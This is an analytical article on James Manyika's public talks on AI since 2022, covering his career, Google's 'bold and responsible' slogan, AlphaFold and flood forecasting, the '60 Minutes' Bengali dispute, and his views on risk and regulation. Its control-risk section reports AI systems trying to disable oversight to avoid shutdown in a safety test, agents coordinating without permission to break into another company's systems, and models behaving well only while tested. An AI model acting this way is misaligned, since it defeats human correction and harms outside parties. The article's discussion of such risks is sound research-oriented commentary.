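# James Manyika's talks and interviews on AI since 2022

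## James Manyika and the record of his talks

James Manyika is a Zimbabwe-born computer scientist and Google executive. Since joining the company in January 2022, he has become one of its main public voices on AI, speaking at the World Economic Forum in Davos, at policy institutes and universities, and on podcasts, radio and television. His recurring subjects are what AI has done for science and the public, what could go wrong and who should regulate it, whether poorer countries will get access to it, and what it will do to jobs. He has worked on most of these for decades as a scientist, economic researcher and government adviser, and now speaks about them as a senior executive at a company that sells the technology.

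### Career and offices

Manyika's undergraduate thesis at the University of Zimbabwe, which he published in 1993, was on an artificial neural network, a program that learns from examples and is loosely modelled on the brain. He told the story to the technology journalist Casey Newton in May 2026, in Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*. He then went to Oxford on a Rhodes scholarship for a doctorate in AI and robotics. Most researchers at the time thought neural networks were a dead end. In a 2023 profile for the *Washington Post*, Gerrit De Vynck reported that Manyika's advisers warned him not to mention them "because no one will take you seriously."

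Manyika spent more than 25 years at the consultancy McKinsey, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' biographical page *James Manyika*. For thirteen of those years he led the McKinsey Global Institute, the firm's economic research arm. His views on work date from his time there. Nearly a decade ago he co-wrote the institute's *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*, a study of automation and employment that he still cites.

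At Google, Manyika took a new post reporting directly to the chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet, according to McKinsey's *James Manyika*. De Vynck called the job "part ambassador and part internal strategist". Manyika took Google's message to academics, think tanks, journalists and officials, and explained to Google's executives how their technology was affecting the world. The job grew in April 2023, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, took charge of core AI research and Manyika took over the rest of the research division, including its work on climate, health care, privacy and quantum computing. He now also runs Google Labs, which builds new AI products. The AI for Good Global Commission's *Commissioner — James Manyika* gives his title as president for research, labs, technology and society, while Google's *James Manyika* and press reports from the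 autumn of 2026 give it as senior vice president.

Alongside his job at Google, Manyika was vice chair of the US National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress established to advise the president. From October 2023 he and the Spanish politician Carme Artigas also co-chaired the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 39 people from 33 countries. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024.

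He most recently joined the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN and its telecommunications agency, the ITU, convened in July 2026 to bring together technology executives and heads of state. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) named the commission's co-chairs as Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce.

### The TIME100 AI listing

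In September 2023, *TIME* included Manyika in its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI. In the Daily Tribune's reproduction of the list, he appears under "Shapers", near Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal.

*TIME* named Manyika one of the most influential people in AI mostly because of his reach. "Few AI leaders are as well-connected", began its profile, which the Zimbabwean newspaper The Herald reprinted as *Manyika named among most influential people in AI*. The profile also cited his breadth of experience and his broad oversight of Google's AI research, including wildfire tracking and flood forecasting. It stressed his warnings as well. In May 2023 he had signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, and he traced his caution to his childhood in white-ruled Rhodesia,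 where the government could have done a great deal of harm with facial recognition.

TIME (2023) asked industry leaders and dozens of expert sources for nominations to the list. In *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, the magazine's editor in chief, Jacobs (2023), described the list as "a map of the relationships and power centers" behind the technology. Manyika's inclusion is therefore fair evidence that well-informed people in 2023 thought him influential. It isn't evidence that he is right, since the list also includes Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two AI ethics researchers whom Google had fired and who disagree with the company on many issues. Jacobs also disclosed that *TIME*'s owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff, had invested in AI start-ups. Nothing suggests that these investments affected Manyika's selection, but Marc Benioff now co-chairs the commission on which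 Manyika sits.

### "Bold and responsible"

The phrase "bold and responsible" appears in nearly all of the talks. Google uses it to mean pursuing the benefits of AI ambitiously while managing its risks, and Manyika helped to write it. According to De Vynck, it came out of months of discussion between Manyika, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and a few colleagues, and first appeared in a blog post in January 2023. Within months it was in every executive interview on AI and in the company's quarterly financial reports.

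At Google's developer conference in May 2023, Manyika acknowledged "a natural tension between the two" words, bold and responsible, and argued that a company can only be bold in the long run if it is responsible from the start. He seems to mean that careless products would lose Google the trust that its more ambitious ones will need. On a Salesforce podcast, *Reskilling the World for AI feat. Google's James Manyika*, he denied that the phrase was a contradiction and again spoke of embracing the tension. He defines boldness in terms of usefulness rather than speed, and told De Vynck that it "doesn't mean hurry up." His example was Bard, Google's first public chatbot. Google launched it on an older model that had gone through more training and adjustment, and held back a more powerful one that was less proven. He told *TIME* that he could accept rivals going first, because "the only race here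 is to get it right."

De Vynck found people who were not persuaded. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Sydney who had been a visiting researcher at Google, said that "it just sounds like a slogan." Tamara Kneese of the research nonprofit Data & Society complained that Google's AI products were already causing harm, and that the big companies were calling for regulation while shipping products with little oversight. De Vynck's account of Bard is also less flattering than Manyika's. In it, Google rushed Bard out to catch up with OpenAI's ChatGPT, still labelled it an "experiment" months later, and had not stopped it from making up information.

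Both accounts of Bard can be true, since a company can rush a product out and still choose the safer model for it. Johnson's complaint is harder to answer because the phrase contains no test that a product must pass before launch, so an outsider cannot use it to predict when Google would wait. By the autumn of 2026, Manyika was using more specific wording. *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes him as telling Bloomberg that "capability development should not outrun our ability to manage risks and complexities." That states a condition, but leaves open who would measure capability and the ability to manage risks, and what Google would do if capability developed faster.

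### Where he has spoken

The records of these appearances vary widely in quality. The best is a verbatim transcript, published in December 2024 by Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, of his conversation with Gillian Tett of the *Financial Times*. It includes half-finished sentences. The venture capital firm Greylock published a similar transcript of a 2022 interview. Platformer published an edited text and released the whole conversation as audio and video. Nuwer (2026) also edited Manyika's answers for length in *James Manyika*, a *Scientific American* interview about the state of American science.

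Other events are known mainly from what a reporter chose to quote. *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating* (Robison, 2022) covers his talk at a Fortune conference. *Global South more optimistic about AI than the US, Google exec says* (Capelouto, 2026) covers a September 2026 event held by the news site Semafor, and The Root's *James Manyika* briefly mentions an earlier appearance in the same series. The written record of Aspen Ideas' podcast *How Do We Put Guardrails on A.I.?* consists of short show notes that give no recording date.

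The table lists the main appearances. A dash means that there was no interviewer or that the record names none.

| Date | Venue | Interviewer | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Greylock's Iconversations series | Reid Hoffman | Transcript, audio and video from Greylock |
| November 2022 | Google | Thomas Friedman | Recorded conversation |
| December 2022 | Fortune Brainstorm AI | Alan Murray | Press report by Robison |
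| April 2023 | CBS, "60 Minutes" | Scott Pelley | Television segment |
| May 2023 | Google's developer conference | — | Quotations in De Vynck |
| May 2023 | Marketplace, US public radio | — | Radio interview |
| November 2023 (release) | Aspen Ideas | Thomas Friedman | Podcast audio with show notes from Aspen Ideas |
| 2024 | John F. Kennedy Jr. Forum, Harvard | — | Public forum |
| 2024 | "Possible" podcast | Reid Hoffman | Podcast audio |
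| September 2024 | Semafor, The Next 3 Billion, New York | — | Brief mention in The Root |
| December 2024 | Chatham House, London | Gillian Tett | Full transcript from Chatham House |
| January 2025 | World Economic Forum, Davos | — | Conference appearance |
| November 2025 | Hinton Lecture | — | Lecture |
| January 2026 | World Economic Forum, Davos | — | Conference appearance, mentioned in Platformer |
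| May 2026 | Platformer | Casey Newton | Edited interview, full audio and video from Platformer |
| June 2026 | *Scientific American* | Rachel Nuwer | Edited interview by Nuwer |
| September 2026 | Semafor, The Next 3 Billion | — | Press report by Capelouto |
| By October 2026 | Bloomberg | — | Second-hand report by Kanchwala |

Kanchwala's article is poor evidence that Manyika repeated his remark about jobs to Bloomberg. The article moves from the Bloomberg interview to the remark without naming a new source, and the remark matches, word for word, what Manyika had said to Newton five months earlier.

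The table has no row for the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York policy institute. Manyika sits on its board and co-chaired its task force on US innovation and national security, but searches of its website found no event or transcript since 2022 in which he speaks about AI.

### Friendly hosts and harder questions

Several of the hosts know him well. Greylock introduces Hoffman, its general partner, as Manyika's "longtime friend and colleague", and Hoffman had him back on "Possible" two years later. Friedman, a *New York Times* columnist, interviewed him first at Google and then for Aspen Ideas, the Aspen Institute's festival. Manyika used to sit on the institute's board, and *James Manyika*, an Aspen Ideas biography from his McKinsey years, lists McKinsey as an underwriter of the festival. Interviews like these present his positions at length and in his own words, but they are a weaker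 guide to how well those positions withstand a skeptic's questions.

The Chatham House transcript contains both kinds of questioning. Tett introduced Manyika warmly, saying she had known him since he ran McKinsey's "brains trust", and first asked what had made it such a remarkable week for Google. He talked about a new quantum chip, a Nobel Prize for two colleagues, the release of the Gemini 2.0 model and flood forecasts for 100 countries. The risks of AI came up only when Tett read out a question from an online viewer, Paul Mack, who asked whether Manyika was worried about keeping AI under control, given reports that an OpenAI model had tried to avoid being shut down. Tett added that he could not just blame a competitor. Manyika then set out the risks as he sees them, including loss of control. Without Mack's question, readers might have thought he had little to say about them.

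It is also unclear how far he speaks for Google to governments. When Tett described him as the company's interface with government, he corrected her, saying that a colleague led public affairs and he only "dabbled" in it. In 2023 that colleague was Kent Walker, who ran Google's lobbying and legal teams. De Vynck reported that year that Walker and Manyika had been meeting politicians in the United States and abroad to discuss AI regulation, and quoted Walker calling Manyika "a very thoughtful external spokesperson for us." Manyika may well have done less of this by the end of 2024, but "dabbled" understates the role De Vynck described.

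Newton pointed out that Manyika now worked for "one of the biggest beneficiaries of the current AI boom" and asked how he could tell whether he was hearing the labour economist in his head or the Google executive. (Newton disclosed that his own fiancé works at Anthropic, a rival AI company whose job forecasts Manyika disputes.) Manyika replied that he heard both, but that the second was "less the SVP at Google" than the AI researcher in him, who is thrilled by the pace of the technology and expects enormous change very quickly. The labour economist answers, "Hang on a second", because economies absorb new technology slowly and unevenly.

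Newton had asked about a commercial interest, but Manyika answered a slightly different question by describing a disagreement between two kinds of expertise. The commercial interest is real. Later in the interview he complained that people in AI who talk of wiping out half of all jobs are scaring the public and may be holding the technology back, and a company selling AI has good reason to want a calmer public. But he held much the same view of jobs at McKinsey, years before Google employed him, so he did not get it from his job there. He also says things that don't help Google. He told Newton that the productivity gains he hopes for from AI have yet to show up in the economy as a whole, and that the world has not made much progress on governing the technology since his work for the UN.

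## What he says AI has done for science and the public

Manyika is still waiting for AI to raise productivity, but he argues that it is already producing results in science. He sees AI as a general-purpose technology, useful in almost every field, like electricity. He also sees it as what economists call an invention for inventing, a tool that helps people discover other things. On this view, one improvement in AI can speed up work on proteins, materials and weather at once. He told *Scientific American* that AI lets researchers tackle whole families of questions together, and gave the example of going "from predicting one protein to predicting all of them."

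He thinks most people miss this because the benefits reach them indirectly. He told Platformer that someone who gets a flood alert on their phone will thank whoever sent it, without thinking that AI made the alert possible. The same goes for a patient who has a good cancer screening. In *Introductory Notes*, his opening essay for an issue of the journal *Dædalus* on AI and science, Manyika (2026) adds that people use chatbots themselves but rarely see AI's part in research. Many therefore think scientific progress from AI is still to come, when some of it has already happened.

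That could explain why public opinion might lag behind the benefits. But people who can't see what AI did for them also can't confirm that it helped, so the evidence has to come from studies that compare results with and without AI. Manyika himself warns that the steady stream of announcements has included exaggeration, false claims and computer-simulated breakthroughs that failed in the real world.

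### AlphaFold

His main example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system for which Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it.

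Biologists can read the order of a protein's amino acids from its gene fairly easily, but finding the protein's shape is much harder. In X-ray crystallography, the traditional method, a researcher purifies the protein, crystallizes it, fires X-rays through the crystal and works out the positions of the atoms from how the rays scatter. Manyika says this used to take three or four years for a single protein.

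In 1972 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that a protein's amino acid sequence alone determines its shape. In principle, a computer could predict the shape from the sequence, but a typical protein could fold in so many ways that no computer could try them all. AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had already worked out. It compares a new sequence with related sequences from other species and picks out amino acids that tend to change together, which suggests that they touch in the folded protein. From these clues it calculates a position for each atom and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. DeepMind ran it on more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science, and put the results in a free database.

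Free access matters most to researchers without a well-equipped laboratory. Before AlphaFold, Manyika told Platformer, they had to wait until somebody else had worked out the structure of the protein they needed, and "now you just look it up." In *AI is transforming science*, a 2026 article for *Fortune*, Manyika and Hassabis report that more than a third of the AlphaFold database's users work in low- and middle-income countries. Their examples include scientists in Malaysia studying melioidosis, a disease deadlier than dengue, and scientists in India breeding soybeans to resist a fungal rot.

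Some descriptions of the time saved are less convincing. On the CBS programme "60 Minutes", according to Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*, Hassabis multiplied 200 million proteins by the five years a doctoral student might spend on each, and got a billion years of work. But nobody would have studied most of those proteins, so the result reflects the size of the database, not the time saved. Manyika's claim that scientists can now condense "hundreds of years of research into months or even days" is also less convincing, because AlphaFold shortens only one stage of research. Scientists still have to check its predictions in the laboratory, as Manyika himself says, and knowing a protein's structure is only an early step towards a drug or a hardier crop.

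### Flood forecasting

Google forecasts floods caused by rivers overflowing their banks. A forecasting model estimates how much water a river will carry over the coming days, using weather forecasts and information about the land that drains into it. Traditional models need years of measurements from gauges on each river, and many poorer countries have few gauges. Google's model learns how rain and terrain affect rivers that have gauges, then applies this to rivers that don't.

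When the forecast for a place passes a danger level, Google shows a warning on Flood Hub, its public map, and can send alerts to phones. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google found that the company's forecasts of extreme floods up to five days ahead were at least as reliable as a leading global system's same-day estimates, even for rivers without gauges. Manyika now speaks of more than six days' notice. He told Chatham House that five to seven days is enough to save lives.

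### How his figures grew

Manyika has often updated his figures. The table also includes his January 2026 appearance in Davos, as summarised in Business Today's *James Manyika Tells How AI Is Compressing Centuries Of Scientific Discovery* (2026).

| Date | Source | AlphaFold users | Flood forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Chatham House | — | Over 100 countries, about 700 million people |
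| January 2026 | Business Today | Over 3.5 million | — |
| February 2026 | Manyika and Hassabis | More than 3 million | Over 150 countries, more than 2 billion people |
| Early 2026 | Manyika in *Dædalus* | More than 3.3 million | — |
| May 2026 | Platformer | As many as 3.5 million | 150 countries, more than 2 billion people |
| June 2026 | *Scientific American* | More than 3 million | More than 150 countries, over 2 billion people |

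The AlphaFold figures for 2026 vary because some are rounded more than others. They are counts of people who have used the database, so someone who looked up one protein out of curiosity counts as much as a laboratory that relies on it every day.

The flood figure of two billion is the number of people who live in places that the forecasts cover. Far fewer will have faced a flood since coverage began, and fewer still will have received a warning, believed it and had somewhere to go. So the figure shows how many people the system could help, but not how many it has helped. To find that out, researchers would have to compare deaths or losses in places that received warnings with those in similar places that did not.

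Two other figures in the *Fortune* article come closer to measuring actual use. Doctors have used a Google model 600,000 times to screen for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable cause of blindness, and the Indian government has sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers to help them decide when to plant. Even these figures count screenings and forecasts sent, rather than eyesight saved or harvests improved. The article's "at least 6 million more" eye screenings are planned for the next decade.

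### New crystals and breast screening

At Chatham House, Manyika said that Google had "discovered" more than 2.2 million new crystals, of which about 380,000 were stable enough to make. Better batteries and computer chips depend on new materials, but these crystals were predictions. A DeepMind system called GNoME proposed the structures, and calculations then estimated which would hold together rather than break down into other compounds. A crystal that passes this test may still be impossible to make or have no practical use.

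Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the list in the journal *Chemistry of Materials* in 2024. They found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were trivial variations on known materials, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements. They thought the underlying method was sound, however. Google DeepMind stood by its paper and replied that other laboratories had already made hundreds of the predicted materials. That is good evidence that some of the predictions are right, but hundreds is a tiny share of 380,000, and a material that can be made isn't necessarily useful. "Candidates" would be a more accurate term than "discoveries" for the crystals on the list.

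Manyika told Platformer in May 2026 that Google had just published a year-long study in *Nature* of AI-assisted breast screening, with over 200,000 patients of Britain's National Health Service. He said it showed that screening with AI was more accurate and could detect cancer earlier. A study of that size could give much better evidence of public benefit than a count of users, but he didn't say how many more cancers the AI found, how many healthy women it wrongly flagged, or whether its readings affected anyone's care.

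"More accurate" can also mean several things, as Mitchell (2024) illustrates with cancer detection in *Oversight of AI*, her written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. A test can be good at finding cancers or good at avoiding false alarms, and one overall score can hide a weakness in either. Earlier detection helps a patient only if earlier treatment changes the outcome. Manyika also mentioned work on tuberculosis screening, which matters most in places with few specialists.

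### The "60 Minutes" claim about Bengali

The most public dispute over one of Manyika's claims began on April 16, 2023, when "60 Minutes" broadcast a report on Google's AI. Much of what he said was careful. He explained that the chatbot Bard predicts the next word from patterns in its training text, and said it was not sentient, even if it sometimes sounded that way. He also asked Bard about inflation, and it recommended five books, none of which existed. AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* gives one of the titles, *The Inflation Wars*, which Bard credited to Peter Temin, a real economist at MIT.

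The trouble came in a passage on "emergent properties", skills that AI systems pick up that their makers did not expect. The narrator said that a Google program had adapted "on its own" after someone prompted it in Bengali, a language "it was not trained to know." Manyika said that, after very little prompting in Bengali, the program "can now translate all of Bengali." He added that Google was trying to reach a thousand languages.

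The program was PaLM, the language model behind Bard. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's own paper on PaLM listed Bengali in the training data. BuzzFeed News reported the share as 0.026%, and Fox News as 0.006%. PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so 0.026% would be about 200 million tokens. Mitchell said that a model trained on Bengali will easily draw on that training when prompted in Bengali, and called the broadcast "disinformation" that served Google's public relations.

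Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to Manyika's own words, asking what "all of Bengali" meant and how Google had tested it. She also argued that talk of mysterious abilities makes AI harder to regulate because it shifts responsibility from the companies to their systems.

Google spokesperson Jason Post told BuzzFeed News that the company had never claimed PaLM had no training in Bengali. PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but Google had not trained it to translate or answer questions. Post said it had learned those skills "on its own". A year earlier, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, went further, telling a developer conference that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning the same sentence in both languages. Mitchell told the Senate subcommittee that she doubted this.

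She was right to. A month after the broadcast, *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) reported that PaLM's training data contained translations that had got in by accident, for example on web pages with text in two languages. The three researchers, two of whom worked at Google, found more than 30 million pairs of matching sentences across 44 languages, including 43,046 in Bengali and English. Their automatic search will have made some mistakes, but probably not enough to account for so many pairs.

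Their tests also lend some support to Manyika's remark about prompting. Asked to translate from English into Bengali with no examples, PaLM wrote in the right language only about two-thirds of the time. With five sample translations in the prompt, it did so every time, and its translation quality score rose from 27.8 to 47.2 out of 100. It was still some way from mastering "all of Bengali". With five examples, it scored 35.4 for translating Bengali into English, against 47.2 for French.

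It is less clear how much PaLM relied on the accidental translations. Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models with and without them. In translating French and other common European languages into English, the smallest model's score fell from 12.5 to 5.1 without them, but the score of a model eight times larger fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. Larger models may need fewer ready-made translations, which would fit Google's view that PaLM learned much of the skill on its own. The experiment is weak evidence about Bengali, because neither small model could translate the rarer languages well.

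CBS's narration was therefore wrong, and so was Pichai's earlier claim. Manyika never said that PaLM had no training in Bengali, and he was right that a little prompting helped a lot. But "all of Bengali" was an exaggeration, and in the broadcast he did not mention that PaLM had already been trained on a great deal of Bengali. Many viewers must have believed that it had learned a language from scratch.

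### What he says science needs next

Manyika's main worry about AI in science is that too few researchers can use it. He told *Scientific American* that universities, companies and governments need to "reset" how they work together. Training a large AI model takes more data and computing power than most universities and national laboratories have, so he wants academic scientists to work closely with the leading AI companies. In *Fortune*, Manyika and Hassabis call for wider access to tools, infrastructure and partnerships, and say that no company or government can provide these alone.

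He is right about the shortage, and AlphaFold is a good example of what a company can give to science. But Google is one of the companies he wants academics to work with, and partnerships would leave it in control of the most powerful tools. Governments could instead pay for computers on which universities train their own models. That would cost a lot of public money, and Manyika doesn't say how much he would like governments to spend. AlphaFold 3, a later version that he praised at Chatham House, shows why control matters. DeepMind published it in May 2024 without the code that other scientists needed to check and build on it. Many of them protested, and DeepMind released the code that November for non-commercial use only.

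## Risks, regulation and countries left out of AI

Manyika divided the risks of AI into four kinds at Chatham House in December 2024, after Gillian Tett read him a viewer's question about an OpenAI model that had reportedly resisted a shutdown. Performance risks arise when a system gives wrong answers, makes things up or behaves unsafely. He thinks these are getting smaller. Misuse, such as deepfakes, could come from "two people in a garage", terrorists, companies or governments. The third kind is complex changes to society, for example in education and work, which could turn out well or badly. The fourth is control risk, in which people lose the ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system.

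The list is useful because each kind of risk needs a different response. A company can reduce errors by testing its products, but testing won't help a government decide how to reorganise its schools. Misuse requires security and policing. Control risk is unusual because researchers may have to solve the problem before anyone builds the system that poses it.

### How seriously he takes control risk

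Manyika told Chatham House that he didn't think AI was "anywhere close" to escaping control. But he said people should be working on the problem now if there was "any tiny chance, you know, 0.0001%" of it happening. He appealed to the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a grave danger before they are certain of it.

A 0.0001% chance, or one in a million, of eight billion people dying amounts to an average of 8,000 deaths. That would justify a serious research programme, but not holding back a product likely to save more lives. A 10% chance would justify far stronger measures. Manyika was illustrating how small a risk would still deserve work, and gave no estimate of his own.

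Two weeks later, on BBC radio, Geoffrey Hinton put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20%, at least 100,000 times Manyika's figure. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, and a visiting researcher from his circle had suggested the topic of Manyika's undergraduate thesis. Hinton has not softened his view since. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his warning that AI systems will soon be much smarter than people.

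People who rate the risk this highly usually start from the fact that developers train AI on examples instead of writing out its behaviour, so developers can't be sure what it will do in a new situation. Whatever goal a system ends up with, it will probably achieve more if it stays switched on and gains money, computers or access. It may therefore resist correction even though nobody wanted it to. If it can recognise a test, it may behave well until the test is over. People might then discover the problem only when the system is too capable to stop.

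There was already some evidence for this when Manyika spoke. The shutdown story came from tests by Apollo Research, a British safety organisation, which told OpenAI's o1 model to pursue a goal at all costs and let it find out that its operators planned to shut it down. The model tried to disable their oversight in 5% of runs. The test was artificial, and Manyika could fairly have said so, but he did not discuss it. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that hundreds of OpenAI agents had coordinated without permission during a security test and broken into another company's systems. This was still far from a permanent loss of human control, but "anywhere close" was much easier to defend in 2024 than after this incident.

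Others think the whole subject is a distraction. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on the public. Talk of godlike machines can flatter the companies that build them, but that doesn't explain the warnings from Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, takes the risk seriously and doubts that human institutions are mature enough for the power AI is about to give them, but he also criticises "doomerism" and quasi-religious ways of thinking about risk. Manyika told Platformer that he usually describes the benefits to doomers and the risks to optimists.

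### Whether his view has changed

Robison reported that Manyika named labour-market disruption, technology that doesn't work as expected, and deliberate misuse as risks at the *Fortune* conference in December 2022. Control risk was not among them, but Manyika had included the safety and control of increasingly powerful AI in a list of hard problems he drew up earlier that year for AI2050, a research-funding programme he chaired with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

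The extinction statement he signed in May 2023 went further, calling for the risk to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This is hard to reconcile with his remarks at Chatham House eighteen months later, because hardly anyone thinks the chance of nuclear war is as low as one in a million. He may have meant only that the stakes are comparable. The notes to his 2023 Aspen podcast don't settle the matter. They mention malicious use and "runaway negative outcomes", but Aspen Ideas quotes him only as calling for a "collective conversation" between companies, governments and citizens.

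In November 2025, Manyika gave the Hinton Lecture, which is named after the British engineer Lord Hinton, not Geoffrey Hinton. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *About the Hinton Lecture* gives his title as "AI 2050: Thought experiment updated". The original thought experiment, which Wladawsky-Berger (2024) discusses, was his essay "Getting AI Right". In it, he imagines that AI has turned out well by 2050 and considers what people must have done to bring that about. The Royal Academy's description of the lecture includes the same question, and nothing in it suggests that he now thought loss of control more likely. The question is also close to what he had said in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Spring 2022 Bulletin* (2022), where he made his support for AI "contingent" on getting several things right.

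His tone was firmer by the autumn of 2026. "The dangers have always been real," he told Bloomberg, according to Kanchwala, and any risk of an existential crisis has to be taken seriously. Neither remark mentions the OpenAI agents. In September, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika argued in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (2026) that artificial general intelligence may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any single model, and that people must learn to govern them. This picture of control risk is more current than the lone computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that the viewer at Chatham House had in mind. Manyika seems to have become more willing to talk about control risk, but he has never said how large he thinks it is.

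### "Too important not to regulate"

Manyika's view of regulation has hardly changed since 2022, when he told *Fortune*'s audience that "many of us embrace regulation". He usually says that AI is too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well. The first half is company policy, and Sundar Pichai wrote much the same in the *Financial Times* in January 2020. By regulating well, Manyika means that rules should both prevent harm and make useful applications possible.

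Manyika repeated the line in Davos in January 2025, Reynolds reported in *Google's James Manyika says AI is already being 'democratised'*. Two months later, Ajay Banga, the president of the World Bank, shared a stage with Manyika and attributed a very similar line to "a friend of mine". Banga added that regulating a technology too early can stifle it, and that rules made too late may be unable to rein it in.

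At Chatham House, an online viewer named Mark Robertson asked whether anyone should believe technology companies that claim to welcome regulation. Manyika replied that he couldn't speak for the whole industry, but that Google had said it welcomed regulation "quite a few times". He then moved on to what good regulation would do. Repeating a claim is weak evidence that a company means it, and he didn't name a law that Google had supported against its own interests.

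Google accepts some AI regulation but tends to prefer a single set of light rules. In 2024 it objected to SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models test them for catastrophic risks. The governor vetoed the bill. In March 2025 Google asked the US government to override state AI laws with a single federal framework. That July it signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while warning that the EU's rules could slow the technology down in Europe. There can be good reasons to prefer a single set of light rules. But a company can oppose almost any bill by saying it doesn't regulate well, so it is as hard to hold Google to the formula as to "bold and responsible".

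Companies may also want regulation for selfish reasons, since a large firm can afford paperwork that would ruin a small rival. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that the heads of rival companies who now back a slowdown may be acting out of self-interest, but they also warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. A selfish motive doesn't make a rule bad, but it is a reason for someone other than the companies to write it.

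### Power in a few companies

Tett asked Manyika whether it worried him that so few companies were leading AI research, and whether Silicon Valley had captured American politics. He replied that when he was a doctoral student, the best work was going on in universities such as Oxford, Stanford and Toronto. Research then moved to "a few companies in a few countries," he said, because the methods that later proved most successful need enormous computing power.

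He expected this to change. Researchers were working on smaller, cheaper models, partly because of the energy large ones use, and start-ups could build on models that anyone can download. He also pointed out that many more companies make AI applications than do frontier research, and that several of the largest technology firms are not at the frontier.

He was partly right. A month later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free model that came close to OpenAI's best on many reasoning tests. But a start-up that builds an application on Google's models is Google's customer, and Google can change the price or withdraw the model. The large companies are also tied to one another. In April 2024 Britain's competition regulator counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same handful of firms, including Google.

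Manyika never said whether the concentration worried him, and he didn't address the question about politics, which bears directly on control risk. Walther (2026), in *Tech Companies Can’t Stop an AI Apocalypse Alone*, argues that humanity can't rely on a handful of companies to prevent a catastrophe. Manyika would probably agree, because he wants governments and the public involved. But cheaper models would do little to give them a say in what the leading companies build.

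### What countries agreed at the UN

His best evidence that governments can cooperate on AI comes from the UN advisory body. He told Chatham House that its members, from very different countries and professions, had settled on basic principles "pretty quickly". They agreed that AI brings great opportunities as well as risks, that its governance should rest on human rights and international law, and that it should serve the public interest and help meet the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets on poverty, health, climate and other problems. In his Platformer interview he added that everyone should be able to take part in developing and using AI.

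Countries disagreed, however, over whether AI needed a new treaty or a new agency, and how either would work. Carme Artigas, Manyika's co-chair, said at a UN event in September 2024 that the body had stopped short of recommending an agency because existing frameworks could do the job, according to GZERO Media's *What the UN sees in AI*. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called it a "minor miracle" that the report existed, and named loss of control as the biggest challenge. Speaking about trust, Manyika said the public must feel that those who develop AI are "held accountable". The body's final report suggested that states might need an institution with powers of inspection and enforcement if the risks became more serious.

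Manyika said that the body's recommendations then went to the General Assembly as part of a package, the Global Digital Compact, and that all countries voted for it "except for seven". According to UN records, however, the Assembly adopted the compact without a vote on September 22, 2024, as an annex to the Pact for the Future. The seven countries had just voted against a motion not to consider a Russian amendment on non-interference in countries' domestic affairs. The Republic of the Congo made the motion on behalf of the African states, and it passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The seven were Russia, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. The error makes little difference to Manyika's point, because no country forced a vote on the package itself.

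Casey Newton asked Manyika in May 2026 whether the world had made progress since then, and he said, "We haven't made much progress." That understates the UN's progress a little. In August 2025 the General Assembly acted on two of his advisory body's recommendations. It set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, who will report each year on AI's capabilities and risks. It also set up a global dialogue on AI governance, an annual meeting of governments and other interested groups, with the first planned for Geneva in July 2026. The UN had also created an office for digital technologies, much like the AI office the advisory body wanted.

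But none of these can order a company or a government to do anything. Henshall (2023) noted in *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do* that the advisory body would have little power. Agreement has also weakened. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, voted against, objecting that the UN was exceeding its mandate. Manyika's verdict is therefore fair if progress means putting the principles into practice.

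### Missed use and "compared to what?"

Manyika took from the advisory body the idea of "missed use", the harm done when people who would benefit from AI do not get it. He said Western members talked about misapplication and misuse, and colleagues from the Global South insisted on adding this third risk. It means regulators should count the harm from not using AI as well as the harm from using it. Missed use is harder to count because nobody records the patients who would have lived if their clinic had used an AI system, whereas a faulty AI diagnosis has an identifiable victim.

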